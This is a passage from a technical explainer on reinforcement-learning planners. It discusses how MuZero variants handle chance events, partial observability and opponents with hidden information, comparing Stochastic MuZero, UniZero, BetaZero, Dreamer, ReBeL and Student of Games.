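| AlphaZero | given | about 500,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | learned, with chance codes | about 510,000 |
| Lookup tables, 1 simulation | given | 423,140 |
| Lookup tables, 140 simulations | given | 488,028 |
| Lookup tables, 1,000 simulations | given | 538,961 |
| Lookup tables, 4,400 simulations | given | 553,499 |
| Guei's best program | given | 625,377 |

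The best program uses expectimax search, which considers every possible new tile, and several refinements specific to 2048. Stochastic MuZero trained with 100 simulations per move, so the fairest comparison is with the lookup-table program that used 140. Stochastic MuZero scores slightly higher than that program without being given the rules. The scores come from separate tests, and a difference of 10,000 or 20,000 points is too small to rank the programs.

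In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero played against GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program whose "Grandmaster" setting looks three moves ahead. With about 20 legal moves per roll and 21 distinct rolls, that comes to 20 × 21 × 20 × 21 × 20, or about 3.5 million positions. Stochastic MuZero used 1,600 simulations per move in training. Schrittwieser's post reports that it beat the Grandmaster setting with a much smaller search and kept getting stronger as the number of simulations rose. This continued improvement is important evidence because single-player MuZero in chess and MuZero with a biased model both tend to do worse when they search more.

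Stochastic MuZero played as well as MuZero in Go, which has no chance events. The extra machinery did no harm there because the model learned to use only one code. In backgammon it learned to use 21 codes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, without being given any information about dice. This match doesn't prove that every probability is right, but a model that merged some rolls or split others would be unlikely to use exactly 21 codes by chance.

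### The cost of branching on chance

Each simulation adds either an afterstate or a state, so a line of play ten real steps deep takes at least 20 simulations, compared with ten in MuZero. The number of branches is a bigger problem. In backgammon, one move and one roll give about 420 continuations, so 1,600 simulations spread evenly would visit each fewer than four times. The policy prior concentrates visits on a few moves but cannot narrow the range of dice rolls, whereas in a deterministic game a good prior narrows the tree at every level.

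A tree like this depends more on the values at its leaves. Mononofu's settings reflect this by using 100 simulations for 2048 but 1,600 for backgammon. They also use 1,600 for Leduc poker, even though it is a tiny card game, with a comment that it has many possible chance outcomes.

Using Gumbel MuZero's action selection at the root and keeping the chance nodes below it can reduce the number of simulations needed. Guei reports that this combination averaged 394,645 points in 2048 when trained with 3 simulations per move and tested with 50, about three quarters of Stochastic MuZero's score with 100. If the three training simulations go to three different root actions, each one adds an afterstate and estimates its value, and the search never draws a chance code. The search is then a one-step lookahead, which is not affected by the bias of open-loop planning.

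Agents trained with 3 simulations in 2048 even did better than agents trained with 16 or 50. Guei found something similar with lookup tables and the true rules, so errors in a learned model may not be the only reason more search hurts. When he used tree search to produce the training targets, results were best with 50 to 100 simulations. With 800 simulations and little exploration in the training search, they were about a third lower in tests with 50 simulations per move. He leaves the cause open. Trying several budgets when training such an agent is therefore safer than assuming that the largest feasible one is best.

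### How chance codes fail

If a codebook has fewer codes than there are chance outcomes, some outcomes have to share a code, and the model's predictions for that code have the same bias as before. A codebook of 32 was enough for all of Antonoglou and colleagues' experiments, but only just for 2048. Up to 15 cells can be empty after a move, and each may receive a 2 or a 4, so there are up to 30 outcomes. Drawing a card from a full deck has 52. Suppose the forest in the bear game held a teddy, a grizzly and a wolf, and the model had two codes, with the teddy and the grizzly sharing the first. After that code, the recorded hugs would still mostly involve teddies. For the agent that is right 90% of the time, the model would again predict 0.85 for hugging when the true average is 0.25.

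A larger codebook helps only if the search can explore the added branches. Ozair and colleagues combined two small codebooks, which makes the number of available codes grow much faster than the network's output size, but the tree still has to cover every outcome that is likely to occur.

The opposite failure is a codebook that the model doesn't use. If the encoder gives every observation the same code, the code is perfectly predictable and the second part of the chance loss falls to zero. The model is then an ordinary deterministic MuZero, which is right for Go but wrong for a game with dice, even though the loss curve would look very good.

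The chance loss is therefore useful only next to the value it ought to reach. With perfect predictions, a cross-entropy settles at the entropy of the real outcomes. For two dice, with six doubles at probability 1/36 and 15 other rolls at 1/18, that is

6 × (1/36) × log 36 + 15 × (1/18) × log 18 = 3.01

In backgammon, a loss well below 3.01 means that the codes are merging rolls, and a loss near log 32 = 3.47 means that the predictions are no better than a uniform guess over the codebook. In 2048 with eight empty cells, the value corresponding to 3.01 is 2.40. If nobody knows an environment's rules, the target loss is unknown, but one can still count how many codes the encoder uses and check whether each code corresponds to a recognizable event.

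Codes also cover only what the agent observes, because the encoder takes observations as input. If the bear stays hidden in the bushes, there is nothing to encode, and the model correctly treats the two bears alike until one appears. A hidden fact that stays fixed is harder to handle, because the model has to sample it consistently along a whole line of play, which depends on what the latent state retains.

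The test with ten times the normal search budget, already useful for finding errors in g and f, also checks for several of these faults at once. An agent whose model has suitable codes should play better with the larger budget, while one with a biased model tends to play worse. Unchanged strength can have more than one cause. Ozair and colleagues' neutral agents showed no change because their codes described the wrong opponent, but an agent that has already mastered its task would show none either.

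### Chance nodes as a measuring tool

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to study the difficulty of different versions of a puzzle. The player fits random blocks into an 8 × 8 grid and earns a point for each full line. The agent trained on these versions, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, combines Gumbel selection at the root with afterstates and sampled chance codes. Training ran on one machine with four 2017 graphics cards.

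The agent averaged 6,544 points under the usual rules, which let the player choose among three blocks. Games ended at 6,750 points, so this was close to the maximum. The average fell to 4,126 with two blocks to choose from and to 39 with only one. Adding blocks made of five squares also lowered the scores, and the T-shaped one lowered them the most.

Showing the player some of the coming blocks in advance also raised the scores, though by less than offering extra blocks to choose from. The game still draws its blocks the same way, but the observation now includes the previewed ones, so the planner can follow one branch where it would otherwise have to average over all the shapes.

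The collapse with a single block is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that this version is too difficult, but a low score can also come from a search too small for the number of random continuations. With one block in hand, the agent has fewer ways to recover from a bad draw, so it has to plan further ahead through random draws, where a small search budget is weakest. Training the same version with several search budgets would help separate the two explanations.

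## When the agent cannot see the whole state

An agent can often find out a hidden fact before acting on it. A plan that does this must continue differently depending on what the agent learns, but MuZero's search tree has no branches for the different things it might learn. MuZero can still do well in some partially observable problems, even with a single agent, but only under conditions that its training does not guarantee.

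### The belief at the root and inside the tree

An agent that plans over beliefs starts its search tree from a belief that summarizes everything its history implies about the current state. Inside the tree, it updates that belief after each imagined observation, so the plan can branch on what the agent might see. MuZero uses a latent state both at the root and inside the tree, but trains it only for the role the belief plays at the root.

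At the root of the search tree, the representation function h receives the history, and the loss falls when h gives different latent states to histories that lead to different rewards, values or search policies. In Kaelbling and colleagues' tiger problem, the agent should open the right-hand door after two readings that put the tiger on the left, but not after one. A latent state that recorded only the tiger's more likely position would predict the same reward in both cases, so training pushes h to encode the strength of the evidence too. Training can do this only if h's input window still contains the readings and the agent has sometimes opened the door, because the loss never compares the latent state with a belief.

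A belief update by Bayes' rule sums over the transition probabilities T, which requires only the action, and multiplies by the observation probabilities O, which requires the observation. Inside the search tree, MuZero's dynamics function g receives only a latent state and an action, so it can learn the sum but not the multiplication. In the tiger problem, the belief that g can represent therefore stays at 0.5 after any number of simulated listens. At 0.5, opening either door is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and listening seems to achieve nothing.

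### A prize behind one of two doors

In a smaller game, a prize lies behind the left or the right door with equal probability. The agent can open a door, which ends the game with a reward of 1 if the prize is there and −1 if it is not. It can also look, which shows where the prize is and gives a reward of −0.1. Rewards are undiscounted.

A search over beliefs starts from a probability of 0.5 for each door, so opening either one without looking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Looking leads to one of two beliefs, "certainly left" or "certainly right", and in both the best door is worth 1, so looking is worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the value of information as the expected return of an information-gathering action minus that of the best alternative. Here, the value of information is 0.9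 − 0 = 0.9.

Suppose MuZero has trained on games in which the agent sometimes looked but then opened a door at random. For "look", g gives a reward of −0.1 and a single latent state. Half of the recorded games that continued with "left" had the prize on the left, so the predicted reward for "left" is 0, and the same holds for "right". The prediction function f also gives this latent state a value of 0. The search therefore values looking at −0.1 and prefers to open a door at once. More simulations cannot change this, because every path below "look" leads to a door with a predicted reward of 0 or to another look with a reward of −0.1.

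As in the bear game, every path in the tree is an open-loop plan, so no path can represent "look, then open the door with the prize," which requires choosing the door based on what the agent sees.

### How experience can still teach the agent to look

After a real look, the search is different because the history at the new root contains what the agent saw. Random play is enough to train the networks for this case. Whenever the agent saw the prize on the left and then happened to open the left door, the reward was 1, so g can learn to predict 1 for "left" and −1 for "right" after that history. The next time the agent looks, its search finds the correct door.

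The new games then change the value of looking. If the agent opens the correct door with probability p after a look, the latent state that g produces for "look" gets a value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and the search at the start of the game sees the following values:

| Correct door after looking | Value after "look" | MuZero's value of looking | Value in a search over beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
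| 55% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Looking beats opening a door at once as soon as p passes 55%. If the older looks in the replay buffer ended in random choices and the newer ones all ended correctly, the new ones have to make up just over a tenth of the total. (The bias from actions chosen after seeing the outcome does no harm in this game, because it raises the predictions for both doors equally.)

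MuZero can therefore value information by how well the agent currently uses it, while a search over beliefs values it by the best use the agent could make of it. The difference matters most when using the information takes skill, because p then rises slowly. Meanwhile, the agent has to keep looking, but the search gives "look" few visits, so training lowers that action's prior. New looks then come only from the noise at the root and the random sampling of actions.

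An agent that learns from a fixed data set cannot collect new examples of "look". If the recorded player ignored what it saw, a value target built from recorded rewards stays at 0 after "look", and the agent never learns that looking is useful. Reanalyse helps only if the value target comes from the fresh search. A search from a stored position just after a look has the observation in its history, so it finds the correct door and returns an average value at the root well above 0. Training then uses that average as the value target for the latent state that g predicts after "look". EfficientZero V2 uses such search-based targets for its older data, so it should be able to learn the value of looking from recordings where MuZero's older targets would miss it. Nobody seems to have tested this.

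Stochastic MuZero's chance codes would add a branch to the search tree for each thing the agent might see, so the search could give the action of looking a value of 0.9 even if the training data came from a random player.

### Linear control, where no action buys information

In some partially observable problems, the missing branches do not hurt performance. The clearest case is linear quadratic Gaussian control, in which the state changes linearly, Gaussian noise affects both the state and the observations, and the cost is quadratic. The guarantee for learning from costs in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* applies to this setting, as does its earlier version in *Toward Understanding Latent Model Learning in MuZero* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

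The reason that a latent state suffices is easiest to see with a single number x as the state. The belief is then a Gaussian distribution with a mean z and a variance. A standard formula, the Kalman filter, updates the mean:

z′ = az + bu + L(y′ − (az + bu))

Here u is the control input, a and b describe the system, y′ is the new observation and L is a fixed weight. The term in the last brackets is the unexpected part of the observation, which averages zero and does not depend on anything the agent has done. The variance settles at a constant whatever the inputs are, so the expected cost of the state is proportional to z² plus a constant.

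In this setting, the agent therefore cannot reduce its uncertainty by choosing different actions. The surprises lower the expected return of every plan by the same amount, so the agent can plan as if they were all zero, and a deterministic g is enough for that. This argument does not apply to the door game, where looking changes the agent's uncertainty.

The memory problem is also mild. If a = 0.9 and L = 0.5, each step multiplies the influence of an old observation on z by (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45, so only about 0.03% of it remains after ten steps. The method can therefore use only a short window of history.

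MuZero trains its components jointly, whereas the analysed algorithm works in stages. It first applies random inputs to the system and learns the representation by fitting the total cost over the next few steps as a quadratic function of the recent history. It then learns the transitions and finally computes the controller. The guarantee also assumes that every part of the hidden state eventually affects the cost.

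The same analysis found that latent coordinates can become misaligned in MuZero-style training. For example, suppose the latent state has two numbers and the cost to come is the sum of their squares. The states (3, 4) and (5, 0) both cost 25. If training checks only the cost one step ahead, g may output (5, 0) where h would output (3, 4), and the next application of g starts from the wrong state. Predicting costs several steps ahead exposes the error, because the two states develop differently. The drift between h and g in de Vries and colleagues' Mountain Car agents may have a related cause.

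### Memory in the representation function

The agent can use what it has seen only if that information is still available to h at the root. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a memory as a function that condenses the history into a vector, ideally keeping the information needed for later decisions. MuZero's designers can choose among three kinds of memory.

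Stacking frames, as MuZero does with 32 on Atari, is the simplest option, and training needs no gradients through earlier steps. But the agent loses any information that appeared only in older frames. If it looked for the prize 33 steps ago and the screen no longer shows it, both doors are again worth 0, and the agent has to give up reward to look again.

A recurrent network updates a fixed-size vector with each new observation and action, so it has no fixed cutoff after which old observations are dropped. In some problems this vector can even encode the belief exactly. The tiger never moves, so each reading that puts it on the left adds log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to the logarithm of the odds, and each reading on the right subtracts the same amount. From even odds, two readings on the left give 3.47, which corresponds to a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left, the same result as Bayes'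 rule. *Linear Recurrent Memory in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) shows that a linear recurrent network can reproduce the belief exactly in this way in a hidden Markov model (a system with a hidden state that actions don't affect) if the transitions are deterministic.

Recurrent memory is harder to train from a replay buffer because a memory vector saved with an old position was computed with old network weights. The program has to recompute the vector from earlier observations or accept the mismatch. *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) reports that observations unlike the training data "poisoned" recurrent policies long after they appeared, and that agents with long-term memory learned brittle policies that generalized poorly.

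A transformer keeps recent observations as a sequence and learns how much weight to give each one when making a prediction. It does not have to compress them into one vector, but its window is also limited, and its computation grows with the square of the window's length.

### UniZero

*UniZero* puts a small transformer inside a MuZero-style agent. Its encoder turns each observation into a separate latent state. The transformer takes the sequence of latent states and actions and predicts the next latent state, the reward, the policy and the value. The agent stores the transformer's intermediate results for recent steps so the search can reuse them at every node. Unlike MuZero's unroll, UniZero's training uses every observation in a recorded stretch.

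*UniZero* attributes MuZero's weakness with memory to what it calls entanglement, where an unrolled latent state has to hold both the present situation and whatever the agent needs to remember. It therefore objects to consistency losses like EfficientZero's, which tie that state to the encoding of a recent observation. The argument is sound when h receives only the newest observation, but it becomes weaker as h receives more of the history, since the encoding can then contain the memory as well. MuZero's 2019 design, which gives h 32 frames, is much less exposed to this problem than the baselines in the UniZero experiments.

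The first of these experiments used Pong with either four frames or one as input. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. MuZero with a consistency loss learned efficiently from four frames but failed to learn from one within 500,000 steps, while UniZero learned in both cases. A UniZero variant with a recurrent network in place of the transformer also did badly, but the program reset that network's memory every four steps, so the result is weak evidence about recurrent memory in general. The MuZero versions also used a different optimizer and batch size.

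A harder test, VisualMatch, takes place in a grid world where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It sees a colour for one step, spends time among distracting apples, and then has 15 steps to reach the block of the same colour, which gives the only reward. UniZero kept a high success rate as the delay grew to as long as 500 steps. A model-free agent with a transformer got much worse at longer delays, and MuZero performed poorly at every length.

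This MuZero baseline was bound to fail because it received only the current view. With three possible colours and no record of the right one, it could only guess, with a one-in-three chance of being right. The experiment shows that the transformer's memory works over long delays, but not that MuZero would fail with a suitable memory. UniZero also had the advantage of a window that covered the whole episode, the delay plus 16 steps. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would not know in advance how far back it needed to remember.

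VisualMatch also does not test the search inside the tree. The colour appears at the start whatever the agent does, so no action gives the agent more information, and a good memory at the root is enough. *One Model for All Tasks* confirms that UniZero's tree still has one predicted latent state per action. Training fits this state to the next encoding with squared error, so in the door game the state after "look" would be close to the average of "prize on the left" and "prize on the right".

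#### Results on Atari

On Atari 100k, UniZero received one frame at a time and a reimplemented MuZero received four. UniZero had the higher median score and won 15 of the 26 games, but MuZero had the higher mean. De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek later reran UniZero with its default settings and five runs per game, and got far lower scores. Their paper, *Learning to Focus* (2025), also tried two ways of guiding the transformer's attention. One adds a bell-shaped preference for steps a learned distance back, and the other cuts off everything beyond a learned distance. The scores are fractions of the human score:

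| Agent | Reported by | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, four frames | *UniZero* | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| UniZero | *UniZero* | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| UniZero, rerun | De Dios Allegue and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| UniZero with bell-shaped preference | De Dios Allegue and colleagues | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| UniZero with cutoff | De Dios Allegue and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| UniZero with both | De Dios Allegue and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.02 |

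The bell-shaped preference raised the mean score 77% above the rerun of plain UniZero, but the result was still well below the score originally reported for plain UniZero. The two scores for plain UniZero differ by 0.26, more than twice the gain from the bell-shaped preference, and the cause of the difference is unclear. These results don't settle whether UniZero is better than MuZero on Atari.

The results suggest that more memory is not always better. The hard cutoff failed to find a useful length, and a narrow preference worked better than a wide one. In Pong, UniZero itself did better looking back four steps at play time than eight. Most Atari games seem to need little beyond the last few frames, so they are a poor test of memory.

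### Planners that search over beliefs

Planners that hold an explicit belief solve the door game directly, but they must be given a model of the environment. The best known is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search by making each node a history of actions and observations. Each simulation starts from a possible true state sampled from the current belief. At each step, a simulator returns the next state, an observation and a reward, and the search follows the branch for that observation.

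In the door game, half of the simulations sample a state with the prize on the left. Those that choose "look" reach the node "look, saw left", where opening the left door always returns 1. Those that look with the prize on the right reach a separate node. The search can therefore choose a different door at each node, and its estimated value for looking rises from about −0.1 towards 0.9 as it learns which door to choose.

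The estimated value of looking can rise slowly during search. According to *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, planners such as POMCP often spend too few simulations on information-gathering actions, because these delay the reward and help only if a particular sequence of actions follows. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies at the end of one of 32 paths, reached through five junctions. A wrong path gives 0, and looking reveals the right path but reduces the total reward by 0.1. A simulation that looks and then turns at random finds the prize once in 32 tries on average, so looking at first seems to be worth 1/32 − 0.1 ≈ −0.07, while choosing a path without looking seems to be worth 0.03. Looking is really worth 0.9, but the estimate approaches that value only if the search continues to explore the branch.

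*BetaZero* (Moss, Corso and colleagues, 2023) addresses this weakness with learned networks. It combines AlphaZero's training with a search whose nodes are beliefs, each a set of sampled states called particles. To add a node, the program draws a state from the belief, simulates the action and an observation, and updates all the particles. Almost every observation leads to a new belief, so the program limits branching by adding a new outcome to an action only while the number of outcomes is at most kN^α, where N is the number of visits to that action. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, an action with 100 visits has about ten outcomes.

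The policy and value networks receive the mean and standard deviation of the particles. In an ablation, Moss and colleagues gave them only the mean, and learning was much worse, as one would expect from the tiger problem. Even the mean and standard deviation together can lose information. If a robot believes it is equally likely to be at −10 or 10, its belief has the same mean and standard deviation as a bell-shaped belief centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 10.

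Three of the tests were structured like the door game. In LightDark, the agent has to stop exactly at the origin but can locate itself accurately only in a lit region some distance away, so it should first walk away from its goal. In RockSample, it checks rocks from a distance before collecting the good ones. In mineral exploration, it pays for test drilling before deciding whether to mine. The table gives the average return over 100 runs. POMCPOW is an extension of POMCP to continuous problems, and AdaOPS is another planner that uses particles.

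| Planner | LightDark, light at 10 | RockSample, 15 rocks | RockSample, 20 rocks | Mineral exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaZero | 16.77 | 20.15 | 13.09 | 10.67 |
| BetaZero's policy network alone | 13.74 | 10.96 | 2.03 | 8.67 |
| POMCPOW | 0.68 | 11.14 | 10.22 | 9.43 |
| POMCPOW without hand-made heuristics | −5.90 | 10.17 | 4.03 | 5.38 |
| AdaOPS | 5.22 | 20.67 | 11.66 | 3.33 |
| Near-optimal reference | 15.04 | none | none | 11.90 |

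BetaZero's advantage is largest in LightDark, where the detour to the light is long. In mineral exploration, the standard errors are above 2, so BetaZero's lead over POMCPOW means little. AdaOPS did as well as BetaZero with 15 rocks. With 20 rocks, AdaOPS had to use a cruder estimate of the best possible return because its usual one took too much computation.

Search helped BetaZero far more here than it helped most of Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents, which lost little when they played from the policy prior alone. With 20 rocks, the policy network scored 2.03 without search and 13.09 with it. One plausible reason is that BetaZero searches with the true model and branches on observations, so it can find plans that the network has not learned.

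BetaZero needs the transition, reward and observation models in advance. Every new node also requires an update of the whole set of particles. Moss and colleagues compared BetaZero only with other planners that had the same models.

### Learning the belief, or sampling from it

An agent without the rules could try to learn the belief update. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024) train a latent model of the environment that includes how observations arise, then train a second network to update a belief over latent states as Bayes' rule would in that model. Unlike g, this network takes the new observation as an input.

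Two theorems support the method. By the first, the values of the agent's policy in the latent model and in the real environment differ on average by at most L/(1 − γ), where L combines the training errors. By the second, histories with similar learned beliefs have similar values under the best policy if the errors are small. The first bound is loose in practice because L multiplies the error in the predicted transitions by γR/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward in the model. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a transition error of 0.01 alone allows a value error of 99, although no value can exceed 100. Like the bound for MuZero's loss, the first bound also covers only the policy that produced the data.

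The method needs the true state during training but not afterwards. A simulator or extra laboratory sensors can provide it, but an agent with only a screen and a joystick has no way to get it.

Avalos and colleagues compared their agent with a recurrent agent and with DVRL, which also learns beliefs. In a card task that required recalling the suit shown eight steps earlier, only their agent learned to remember. In a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the recurrent agent learned fastest, and their agent eventually matched it. Their agent scored highest in a version of Space Invaders that hid the direction in which the aliens moved. Each result comes from five runs. None of the agents used tree search, so nobody yet knows how well a search over these learned beliefs would work, although the latent model contains everything such a search needs.

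Dreamer needs neither the rules nor the true state. Its latent state has a recurrent part, which carries the history, and a random part. The random part comes from the real observation when the agent acts, and from a learned distribution when the model simulates a future. De Dios Allegue and colleagues describe this design as a compact representation of the belief.

In the door game, an imagined look would show "prize on the left" in half of the sequences and "prize on the right" in the other half. Dreamer trains its policy on such sequences, and the policy sees the sampled outcome before it chooses a door. The policy can therefore learn from these imagined sequences that looking is worth 0.9, even if the recordings come from a random player. Dreamer does not run a tree search when it acts, so the policy must learn this beforehand, and if the model is poor, it will learn the wrong value.

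Tree search can also use sampled futures. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) observes that hidden facts look like randomness when the agent can't use the recent context to tell two situations apart. Its planner samples several continuations for each candidate action and averages their returns. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of each action, but it captures the value of gathering information only if later choices in the tree can differ between the samples.

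The methods differ mainly in what they require and in how an imagined observation can change the plan:

| Method | What it must be given | Effect of an imagined observation | Search when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | recorded play | none | yes |
| UniZero | recorded play and a window length | none | yes |
| POMCP | a simulator | separate branch for each observation | yes |
| BetaZero | transition, reward and observation models | updated set of particles | yes |
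| Learned belief update | true states during training | updated learned belief | no |
| Dreamer | recorded play | sampled latent state | no |

### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to compare these approaches on equal terms. The UniZero experiments compared a transformer that had a full record of the episode with a MuZero that had no memory. They also compared UniZero with DreamerV3 on 18 robot control tasks, where UniZero's mean score was 787 and DreamerV3's was 744. But the agents in those tasks received direct readings of the robot's state, so the result doesn't show how well either handles hidden information. The closest test of MuZero's own design is probably by Hubert and colleagues, who gave Sampled MuZero a recurrent memory and got mixed results at the hardest level.

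A fair test would give MuZero a memory long enough to cover the delay between an observation and the decision that depends on it, and would include tasks in which the agent must give up reward to get information. *POPGym Arcade* would be a good starting point because each of its games has a fully observable and a partially observable version. The drop in score between the two versions measures how much the hidden information hurts an agent, apart from the general difficulty of the game.

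One experiment on a trained agent can show whether its memory is weak or its search cannot predict the benefit of gathering information. The experimenter forces the agent to take the information-gathering action, lets it play on normally, and compares the average return with the value the search had given that action. In the door game, a return of 0.9 against a predicted −0.1 would mean that the agent uses what it sees but its search cannot predict this. The remedy is then more forced looks during training, or a tree that branches on observations. If the forced return is also −0.1, the problem is at the root of the search, where either h has not kept the observation or the networks have not yet learned to use it. Adding a delay between the look and the doors distinguishes these two cases, because a memory problem gets worse as the delay grows.

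## When an opponent holds hidden information

A prize hidden behind a door doesn't respond to the agent, but a poker player with hidden cards chooses how to bet with them and watches the agent's bets for clues. Schrittwieser and colleagues set aside games like poker in 2019. Giving MuZero a longer memory and chance nodes would not be enough to handle them, because the value of a position depends on what both players would have done in situations that never arose.

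### The value of a hand depends on the other hands

Suppose a player holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, the opponent holds a king, and the pot contains 2 chips. The player may bet 2 chips. The opponent can then fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 2 chips, in which case the higher card wins.

The player always bets with the ace, but the value of that bet depends on how it would play the queen. If it never bets with the queen, a bet reveals the ace, so the opponent folds and the ace earns 2 chips. If it always bets with the queen too, an opponent who calls wins 4 chips against the queen and loses 2 against the ace, an average gain of 1. The opponent therefore calls, and the ace earns 4 chips.

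When players hold hidden information, a decision's value depends on the policies that both players follow afterwards and also on those they used, or would have used, before it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe this as the general difficulty of such games in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. For example, to work out what a bet reveals using Bayes' rule, the opponent needs the probability that the player would bet with each hand. Those probabilities are the player's policy, which the rules of the game don't determine.

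MuZero's prediction function gives one value to the latent state reached when a player holding the ace bets. Training can make this value correct for the policies both sides currently follow, but it becomes wrong when the search changes how often the player bluffs with the queen.

### Rock, paper and double scissors

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. Player 1 moves first, and player 2 replies without seeing the move. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. The table gives player 1's points.

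| Player 1's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Average against 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Against the balanced policy, every move is worth 0. A one-move search using these values therefore has no basis for preferring the 40/40/20 mixture to always playing rock, even though an opponent can beat "always rock" in every game by playing paper. When all the values are equal, MuZero's pUCT rule distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy prior, so the search returns about the same mixture as the prior.

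Searching one move deeper makes the result worse, because MuZero's dynamics function computes player 2's position from a latent state that includes player 1's move. The search therefore lets player 2 answer rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. Rock, paper and scissors then appear to be worth −1, −2 and −2 to player 1, and with enough simulations the search settles on rock.

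### Strategy fusion

The search goes wrong because it lets player 2 choose a different reply in each of three situations that player 2 cannot tell apart. This error is called strategy fusion. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) defines it as a policy that gives different action probabilities to two histories that look the same to the player.

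Strategy fusion is best known from determinization, a technique common in programs for bridge and other card games. The program samples possible arrangements of the hidden cards, solves each one as if all the cards were face up, and plays the move with the best average result. This is much easier than solving the real game, but the solutions rely on information that no player has.

In Arjonilla and colleagues' example, player 1 can play ordinary rock-paper-scissors or leave and lose 0.6. Playing is worth 0, because player 2 cannot see player 1's move and can do no better than choose at random. A program that solves the game separately for each of player 1's three moves lets player 2 pick the winning reply every time, so it values playing at −1 and leaves.

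The error can also make the agent overestimate its own prospects. Suppose the game with a prize behind one of two doors had a third option, to wait without penalty. In each sampled world the solver has the prize's location, so it values waiting at 1, because the agent could open the right door afterwards. Looking carries a penalty of 0.1, so its value is only 0.9. The agent therefore waits, and it waits again after every new search.

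Arjonilla and colleagues reduce strategy fusion by solving the first few moves with a method that limits each player to what they know, and treating the hidden information as revealed only after those moves. They prove that delaying the reveal further never increases the number of situations with strategy fusion, and that in a finite game it eventually removes them all. However, each extra move enlarges the game that must be solved.

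Another remedy, information-set Monte Carlo tree search, samples the hidden cards but shares search statistics among all situations that look the same to a player. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) tested it for *Student of Games* in Leduc poker, a tiny game with a six-card deck. They measured exploitability, the average amount a policy loses to its best possible opponent, compared with balanced play. At the best settings they found, the search lost 0.465 chips per hand, almost half the one-chip stake each player puts in at the start. A policy-gradient agent without search lost only 0.078. Removing strategy fusion from the tree is therefore not enough, because the search also has to find the right mixture of actions.

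### Searching over public beliefs

Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL solves this problem by redefining the state. In their example, two people play a card game in which neither may look at their own card. On each turn, a player announces the probability of folding, calling or raising with each of the 52 possible cards. A referee looks at the player's card and draws an action from the probabilities announced for that card. Both players hear the announcement and see the action, so they can update the probabilities of both cards by Bayes' rule.

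This game has no private information, and it is strategically identical to the original if each player's policy is common knowledge. Its state, the public belief state, consists of what everyone has seen plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. In a two-player zero-sum game, every public belief state has a unique value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore identifies the public belief state, rather than the actual cards, as the state from which a depth-limited search can validly restart.

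In the double-scissors game, the public belief state after player 1's move is the mixture that player 1 used. If player 1 plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, the state's value to player 1 is 0. If player 1 plays each move a third of the time, player 2's best reply is rock, and the value is −1/3. If player 1 always plays rock, the value is −1. A search that compares these mixtures can find the 40/40/20 one.

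There are infinitely many mixtures, so ReBeL looks for a good one with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program starts with some policy for every hand of both players and calculates each action's regret, which is how much more the action would have earned than the policy did. In the next round, the program plays each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret, and the average policy over many rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. At the leaves of the search tree, a network takes the public belief state and returns a value for every hand. Because the beliefs there depend on the current policies, the program has to reevaluate the leaves in every round.

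During play, the agent has to guess its opponent's policy, and a small error in that guess can lead to large losses. Suppose player 2 calculates that player 1 plays rock 40.1% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 19.9%. Paper then earns player 2 an average of 0.003, while rock and scissors each lose 0.002, so the best reply is always paper. An opponent who anticipates this plays scissors and wins 2 points every time. ReBeL avoids this problem by stopping CFR at a random iteration and playing that iteration's policy. Any single policy may be lopsided, but Brown and colleagues prove that the policies are close to balanced on average if the value network is accurate.

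In 2020 ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a top professional, and won by 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 0.069. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. Self-play was essential for training ReBeL's value network. In a smaller poker game, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

#### Student of Games

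ReBeL searches to a fixed depth, whereas Student of Games grows its tree during search, as MuZero does. Student of Games alternates between updating regrets throughout the tree and running simulations that add new nodes. Half of the simulations' choices come from a pUCT rule and half from the current CFR policy.

Schmid and colleagues prove that after D searches in a game, the exploitability is at most

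(5D + 2) · (Fε + NU√(A/T))

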